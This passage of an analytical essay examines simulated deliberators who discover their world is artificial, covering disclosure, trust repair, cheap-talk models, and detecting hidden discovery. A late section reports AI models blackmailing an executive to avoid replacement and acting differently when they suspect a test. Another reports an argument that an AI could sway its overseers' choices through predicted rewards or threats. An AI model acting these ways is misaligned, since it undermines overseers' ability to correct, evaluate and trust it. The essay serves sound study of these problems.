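Both the Tuskegee study and the CIA's campaign became public against the wishes of the people running them, so neither case shows the effect of a voluntary confession. There is still good reason to expect the islanders to take the news better from the operators than from a historian who has found a suspicious letter.

A confession is evidence about the operators' intentions. Suppose the islanders think there is an even chance that their operators mean well. They also think well-meaning operators would confess before anyone found out 50% of the time, and bad ones 5% of the time. After a confession, the probability that the operators mean well rises from 50% to 91%. If the islanders find out for themselves, it falls to 34%. These inputs are invented, but confession raises the probability and discovery lowers it whenever well-meaning operators are more likely to confess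 first. A confession raises it less if it comes the week after someone has found the proof, because bad operators would confess then too.

The operators could also choose when to disclose the simulation. They could tell everyone on the same day, so that no faction controlled the account, and they could share the logs, their reasons and the names of the people lost at sea. A historian who found out alone would have only partial evidence and would fill the gaps with guesses.

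The AI company Anthropic faces a much milder version of this choice with real AI systems. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing the model in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. The company hopes to find ways for Claude to trust it when trust matters most. It also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested.

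Under this policy, Claude can know that some of its situations are artificial without knowing which ones. If it recognizes a test, it has less reason to conclude that Anthropic's other statements are false, because Anthropic had already announced that such tests happen. The document states an intention, though, and can't show that trust will follow. The tests are also short compared with a lifetime.

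The operators could tell the islanders from the beginning that their world may have a maker who hasn't told them everything. Discovery would then confirm a warning they had already been given. But every islander would grow up with the suspicion that concealment is supposed to prevent, and many would start to think about who might be watching. Founders copied from living people could instead agree to the deception beforehand and have the memory of agreeing removed. They would then have less to resent, but they couldn't consent for the 6,250 people born later.

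### What apology and later honesty can restore

The apology in the trust game had almost no effect, but it was incomplete. Schweitzer and colleagues list seven things an apology can contain: saying sorry, expressing remorse, blaming oneself, explaining, offering to make up for the harm, asking forgiveness, and promising to behave better. The apology in their experiment contained only the first three and never mentioned the lies. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, used a similar game and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, trust among people who had been lied to was highest when they received both an apology and a promise. The fitted curve for that group levels off at about 73%, compared with 52% for those who received neither, but with around thirty people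 in each group, the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

The operators can say they kept the secret to protect the islanders' judgment, not to exploit them, which is a better explanation than most liars have. But giving it means admitting that they didn't trust the islanders to reason well if they knew the truth. Many islanders would find that insulting, and some would want to prove it wrong.

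If operators denied the deception to a single suspicious historian, the denial could fail, because the islanders have an archive and decades in which to check it. A failed denial would be a second deception, and Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that a second breach may do far more harm than the first. They also describe an earlier experiment that might tempt operators to try denial anyway. People watched an interview with a job applicant accused of filing a false tax return, and they trusted her more when she apologized if the accusation was incompetence, but more when she denied it if the accusation was dishonesty. Those viewers never learned whether she was lying, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a denial is exposed.

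Promises have a different problem, since the islanders can't check whether the operators have stopped reading their minds or editing their memories. They can judge only what reaches them, so the operators should begin with things that are worth having even from someone you don't trust, such as metal, instruments, an end to the forged letters, or a larger island. If the operators kept the saved states, they could also do what no human deceiver can and start running the lost sailors again from the moment before they vanished. A grandfather could row into the harbour sixty years late. This would not undo the sixty years, and his wife might be dead, but his family could see for themselves that he had returned.

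Gifts alone might look like bribes. Brockner and Bianchi (2012), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities*, argue that people respond fairly well to an authority they distrust only when it gives them both a good outcome and a fair process, and that either alone is less likely to work. A fair process would have to give the islanders a real say in whether the deliberation continues, what the operators may observe, and what happens to the island afterwards. It would also have to give them the right to stop, because asking for permission and then ignoring a refusal would be less honest than never asking.

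Time may help more than any of this. If everyone lives to eighty and the discovery comes in year 410, then by year 490 everyone alive will have grown up knowing about the simulation, like adopted children who can't remember being told. That would include everyone who votes on the last charter in year 500. If the discovery came in year 480 instead, every adult voting on the charter would have been alive when it happened, and many would remember it.

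Children can inherit a grievance, however. Alsan and Wanamaker found that in a 1998 survey, 26 years after the Tuskegee study became public, black men who lived closer to Tuskegee still distrusted doctors more. On a simulated island whose world ends a week's sail away, every child would grow up within fifteen kilometres of the harbour where the ship used to come in, so distance might do little to weaken their distrust. A good archive could also help later generations learn of the deception.

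## What the reported conclusions are worth after discovery

Suppose the islanders discover the simulation in year 410, go on meeting, and vote on a last charter in year 500. That charter may be worth less for two reasons. Some clauses may rest on events that the operators invented, and some of the islanders who wrote it may have chosen their words to get something from the operators. The invented events weaken the charters from before the discovery as much as the later ones, because the mainland never existed. Attempts to influence the operators affect only what people wrote once they knew, or suspected, that someone outside would read it.

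### Conclusions that rest on invented facts

Suppose the charter limits every office to five years. The minutes of year 75 justify the limit by citing the founders' memories of mainland rulers who held power for life and grew cruel, and later letters about a governor who starved a rebellious city. The operators made up the memories and the letters, so neither is evidence that long rule makes people cruel. The clause may still be wise. A judge outside the simulation knows real history and can look for real examples to replace the invented ones, but the islanders would have to take the operators' word for them.

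A logical argument can still hold after the discovery. The charter's ban on masters still conflicts with seven-year apprenticeships, even though the mainland was invented. But the islanders can't decide by logic alone which rule to give up. If they kept the ban because of what they believed about mainland rulers, that choice has lost some of its support.

Conclusions about real relationships may also remain valid. When the baker's son died, her neighbours ran her ovens for a season, and she later persuaded the assembly to excuse mourners from common work. A letter from her invented cousin may have given her the idea, but the case for the exemption doesn't depend on who wrote the letter.

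Many arguments mix the two kinds of support. A judge can separate them by asking whether the argument would still work if everyone had known the story was a fable. A tale about a mainland miller who kept a ruinous promise can help people think about promises even if no such miller lived, but it cannot show that towns with honest millers prosper.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) suggests that a simulated guest at a party might feel less need to help the poor in Ethiopia after realizing that the simulation contains no Ethiopia. Likewise, if the islanders once sent forty sacks of grain to a mainland famine, they fed nobody. But their reasons for thinking that people with grain should feed starving strangers still apply wherever such strangers exist.

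Readers can work out how much of a clause's support depended on the stories about the mainland only if the assembly's minutes record reasons as well as votes. Suppose 450 of the 750 adults, or 60%, voted for the five-year limit, and 30% of those supporters would have opposed it without the stories. Support then falls by 135 votes to 315, or 42%, and the clause loses its majority.

Minutes can't show what the islanders would have discussed in a different world. For 400 years the letters raised some subjects and left out others, and the exile made everyone think about rulers. An argument may be in the charter because of the topics the operators chose, even if it relies on no invented premises. This effect is as hard to trace as the selection caused by rewinding.

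### What people might want from their reader

Hanson wrote his essay for anyone who might be living in a simulation, and he thought most simulations of the past would probably be for entertainment. Some of his advice is to be amusing and keep famous people happy. The rest applies uncomfortably well to simulated deliberators whose conclusions someone is waiting for.

| Advice to people who may be simulated | What an islander might do with it |
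|---|---|
| Live a praiseworthy life, in case the simulators reward and punish people | Write clauses that sound wise, whether or not anyone believes them |
| Keep an interesting event from ending, because the simulation may end soon after it | Find reasons to postpone the final vote |
| Stop too many people from becoming confident that they are simulated, if that would end the simulation | Hide the proof, or ridicule the person who found it |
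| Influence whoever is watching, because that is the only way to affect the real world | Use the charter to bargain with the operators or to punish them |

Barrow (2005), in *The infinite book*, found this advice unpersuasive because the right behaviour depends entirely on the simulators' moral stance. If they have a noble purpose, he wrote, a martyr for a good cause might have the best chance of being simulated again. Once the islanders know the purpose of their world, they no longer have to guess what the operators want, which is sincere moral reflection. A skilful flatterer would then imitate sincerity, perhaps with a few brave complaints about the operators, so a judge can't treat such criticism as proof of honesty.

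Delay is even harder to recognize, because careful philosophers ask for more time anyway. If the islanders believe that the operators will switch the island off after the last vote, each year of delay gives them another 1,000 person-years of life, while the operators wait only 8.8 hours. Setting a firm date doesn't solve this, since the assembly can leave the most important article unfinished and hope for an extension. A promise to keep the island running whatever the charter contains would remove the motive, if the islanders believed it, but the operators would then have to pay for the computing power for as long as the promise lasted.

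Anger could change the text as well. A family that lost someone at sea might propose that any ruler who has deceived people must hand over everything to those people. The motive could be revenge or a serious moral conviction, and the family may not know which.

### How much a costless message can tell

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled advice from someone with an interest in the result, which others call cheap talk. A well-informed sender passes a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either party's payoff. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that under further assumptions the message becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

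Suppose the islanders are asked what share of its resources, from 0 to 1, an all-powerful ruler should spend on people it has created. Let t be the answer their reflection would support if they had nothing to gain. The operators want to act on t but don't know it, and consider every value equally likely. Since the discovery, the islanders know that they are such people themselves, so they want t + b, where b is the gap between the two sides' preferences. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the share the operators choose and the share that side wants.

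Suppose b is 0.1. If the operators took exact numbers at face value, the islanders would add 0.1 to every answer. The operators would learn to subtract 0.1, the islanders would then add 0.2, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative. Two vague messages can remain informative. The islanders say "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the operators choose the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When t is exactly 0.3, the islanders want the operators to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they don't mind which message they send. When t is below 0.3, they prefer to say "low" honestly because 0.65 is further than 0.15 from what they want.

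Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general calculation:

1. At every boundary between two ranges, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages. This makes each range longer than the one before it by 4b.
2. The N ranges have to add up to 1, so the shortest has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b.
3. That length must be greater than zero, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

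The result must be below 1. When b is 0.01, seven messages give 0.84 and eight give 1.12, so the islanders can distinguish at most seven conclusions in their messages. When b is 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1. That leaves only one message, which the islanders would send whatever they had concluded, so it conveys nothing about their conclusions.

| Gap b | Distinguishable messages | Typical error when the operators interpret the message | Largest error if they adopt the islanders' number unchanged |
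|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The third column is the square root of the average squared error. The last column shows what happens if the operators bind themselves in advance to adopt whatever number the islanders give. The islanders then have no reason to disguise what they want, so the operators get t + b, which is biased but precise. In every row, this does less harm than trying to interpret a strategic answer. Jain and Roy note that a binding rule with a cap on the adviser's discretion handles small conflicts well. But the islanders would have to believe the operators will follow the rule, and they have good reason to doubt anything the operators promise.

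Uninformative talk is always possible too, however small the gap. In their survey, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain that if the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Both would do better with the most informative arrangement, but each has to expect the other to follow it. If the operators publicly dismissed everything written after year 410 as tainted, they could remove the deliberators' reason to write carefully and so make the later writing uninformative.

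People seem to be more honest than the model predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired participants in a laboratory. The sender saw a number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. As the theory predicts, messages conveyed less information when the pair's preferences differed more. In the most extreme version, the sender wanted an action four higher than the true number, and in theory messages should have conveyed nothing. But when senders announced a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and it was a 1 in 44% of cases. A receiver who knew how senders exaggerated could therefore learn something from the message, and the participants did not move closer to the theory's prediction over 31 rounds.

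Charters also differ from the messages in the model. A charter is mostly arguments, which the judge can check without trusting their author. If an islander points out a contradiction, it doesn't matter whether she hopes for a reward. The islanders also have to live under many of the clauses, so they are unlikely to abolish seven-year apprenticeships just to impress a stranger. The model fits best where the judge has only their word and the clause requires no sacrifice from them, for example when they say how strongly they feel about the rights of simulated people.

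In economics, *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes versions of a sender-receiver game in which lying is penalized, some senders are always honest, or the parties talk more than once. Several of these let more information through. The paper's own result is that random errors in transmission can help both parties. An earlier example by Roger Myerson uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations, so a receiver who sees no pigeon can't tell whether it got lost or never left. That uncertainty can persuade a sender to communicate when a reliable messenger would not. Few judges would want to corrupt a charter on purpose, but the example shows that the clearest channel doesn't always produce the most honest answer.

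### Why the gap may grow or stay small

After the discovery, self-interest may change the islanders' answers, as it does on the question of the share of a ruler's resources. Fear may lead them to favour whatever answers they think will keep the island running. The size of the change also depends on the question, and may be near zero for mourning and apprenticeships but very large for the right to switch off a simulated world.

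An announcement from the operators can widen the gap even if it has nothing to do with ethics. In Jain and Roy's main example, a company's headquarters publishes a forecast of demand and then asks a regional manager about local suppliers. After an optimistic forecast, the manager has more to gain from a large factory, so headquarters has less reason to believe her account of the suppliers. The islanders' position would change in the same way if the operators told them that the AI will control a galaxy, because they could gain much more by exaggerating but would have learned nothing about what is right.

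Jain and Roy also show that news of this kind cannot reduce the expected conflict, since good news in some cases implies bad news in others. Operators who want a smaller gap have to change what is at stake. For example, they could guarantee the island's future and have the people who negotiate over metal and instruments work separately from the people who read the charter.

A shared concern for the outcome could keep the gap small without any of this. Many islanders have spent their lives asking how the powerful should treat the weak. They may care what happens to the billions of people outside, and see that an AI with a bad goal would be a disaster for everyone, themselves included. A teacher who believes in the charter might write what she would have written before the discovery. In the model, if b is zero, the islanders can tell the operators everything. But the operators can't measure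 b by asking, because people who wanted to mislead them would also say they cared about the outcome.

### Discovery that nobody reports

Someone judging the conclusions can allow for the discovery of the simulation only if somebody mentions it. In a March 2001 message quoted in Hanson's reply *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), Mark Walker argued that people should act as if they were not simulated if the experimenters want unaware subjects and end the simulations that become aware. New Scientist (2002) reported that Hanson himself advised telling nobody. On the island, a few members of the drafting committee could follow that advice for decades while everyone else remained unaware.

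Suppose that one run in five hides such a discovery. The judge has a check, perhaps software that looks for sudden changes in how people write, which catches 80% of the hidden discoveries and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Pass the check | Fail the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a discovery | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Hide nothing | 760 | 40 | 800 |
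| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 runs that pass, 40 contain a hidden discovery, so a run that passes still has a 5% chance of containing one. One in five of the runs that fail contains no discovery, and a judge who discards those runs loses conclusions that discovery did not affect.

The 5% depends on figures that nobody would know precisely. If half of all runs hid a discovery, the chance that a run that passed the check was hiding one would be 17%. If the islanders worked out what the check looks for, and it caught only 40% of the runs that hid a discovery, the chance would be 14%. A second check of the same quality would bring the original 5% down to about 1%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. They might not be, because people who are good at hiding something from one reader are probably good at hiding it from another.

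Silence about being simulated can be a clue. Hanson points out that if many people in real history said they might be simulated, a simulated world where too few people said so could be a problem. An island archive should likewise contain the occasional sermon or student essay about whether life is a dream. If these appear every few years until 430 and then stop, the judge should ask what happened in 430, though clever concealers would keep writing them.

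The committee's conclusions can be reliable even if its members discover the simulation and hide it. They may have kept quiet out of fear and still written honestly. But the judge would be wrong about the conditions under which they wrote, and couldn't correct for any motives the discovery gave them.

### What AI models do when they suspect a test

Tests of AI models give some evidence of how behaviour can change when the subject thinks a situation is artificial. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, the company put 16 models in charge of email at fictional firms, and some of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether the situation was real or a test before acting. According to *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5%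 of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

The difference is large, but Claude sorted the cases itself, so the belief may not have caused all of it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the description of the situation but kept the task the same. One small model refused outright 16.5% of the time when they presented a task as real and 10.7% when they presented it as hypothetical. In a wider test with harmful requests, 35 models complied 18% of the time on average. That fell to about 12% when the prompt stressed that the situation was real, and to 13% when it mentioned a grader. So a model can become less careful if it believes nothing is real, and more careful if it believes it is being graded.

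An islander who has discovered the simulation might believe both that someone is testing them and that their actions have no consequences. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models in *EvalDetectBench*: a model may behave well for the first reason or badly for the second. Discovery can also have little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. Language models are weak evidence about simulated humans, but these results suggest that a judge shouldn't assume which way a discovery pushed the charter.

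### Influence from the AI outside

The AI that will adopt the conclusions might also influence them, as critics of Christiano's proposal argued in online discussions in 2012 and 2013. His deliberators can examine the AI before they choose its number, so the AI has a reason to be a system whose predicted behavior, such as rewards or threats, would lead them to choose an easy goal. No message has to enter the simulation, because the deliberators are influenced by their own predictions. One critic considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

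A defender replied that the deliberation should take no input from the AI, and that the people inside should not model it until they know how to do so safely. They could likewise refuse to bargain before they are ready. Unaware islanders already have this protection because they have never heard of the AI. They lose it if they discover the simulation and also learn what the charter is for. They know far too little about computers to predict a particular AI in detail, but a vague hope that it will be kind to an island that gave it an easy goal could still influence a vote. Deliberators with modern computers and their own AI project could make much better predictions, so they would be in more danger.

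### Salvaging the work

The simplest remedy is to use the conclusions people reached before anyone suspected the simulation. If the discovery comes in year 410, the last charter revision before it was in year 400. The judge should have received a sealed copy then, so that nobody could improve it later. But suspicion usually comes before discovery. If a historian began comparing mainland letters in year 362, the last revision free of suspicion was in year 350, and the judge loses 150 of the 500 years of reflection. Private suspicion could have begun even earlier. An old charter also rests on the same invented history as a new one, and the people who wrote it had less time to find their mistakes.

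Old charters are most useful on questions where the islanders now have something to gain. In year 350, they wrote about a sorcerer's duties to the people he dreams into existence without the self-interest that affects anything they write on the subject after 410. They also didn't know then that they were such people themselves.

To find out how much the discovery changed, the operators can restore the state saved in year 400 and run three versions of the next twenty-five years:

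- In one version, they tell the islanders nothing.
- In another, they disclose the simulation and promise never to adopt the islanders' charter.
- In the last, they disclose it and say that they will adopt the charter.

Differences between the undisclosed version and the one with the promise come mainly from learning the truth, which removes false premises but also causes shock and anger. Differences between the two disclosed versions come mainly from having a say in the AI's goal. Simply comparing runs with and without disclosure would mix these effects, and the judge might mistake a correction for a distortion and discard it.

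The comparison has serious limits. The islanders may not believe the promise. A perceptive islander will also notice that a charter used for comparison still affects the outcome, so the operators can honestly promise only that they won't adopt its text. The judge would also need many runs, as it would to test the effect of a repair, and sixty runs of each version would take 4.5 million person-years. If the operators switch off the extra runs afterwards, the islanders will have been right to fear finishing.

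The judge can also ask the informed islanders to review the earlier work. They know the arguments better than anyone outside, and they can mark what each clause of the year 400 charter rests on. If a reviewer says that the five-year limit depended on the story of the governor, the judge can check the minutes, but there is nothing to check if she says only that people no longer believe in the limit. Reviewers may strike out good clauses in anger or approve bad ones to please the operators, and they can't consult most of the people who wrote the charter, who are dead. They also can't forget what they know and judge the old arguments as unaware people would.

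Dividing the review among several groups should help. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports an experiment in which two senders advise a receiver on a question with two parts. Each sender's interests conflict with the receiver's overall but match them on one part, so each can be truthful about that part. The receiver learned more from two senders than from one. On the island, the families of lost sailors could review the clauses on apprentices, and employers could review the clauses on mourning.

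Every group of islanders has a stake in how an AI should treat simulated people, and so do the operators, who would have to pay for better treatment. For the clause on that question, the judge can compare the version written before anyone suspected the simulation with the informed version, and look for reasons that would persuade someone with nothing at stake. If there are none, the judge can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on an AI model because the model seemed to recognize the test. Declining here would leave the AI without an instruction, so the operators would need a temporary rule, perhaps that it should neither create simulated people nor switch any off until someone has a better answer.
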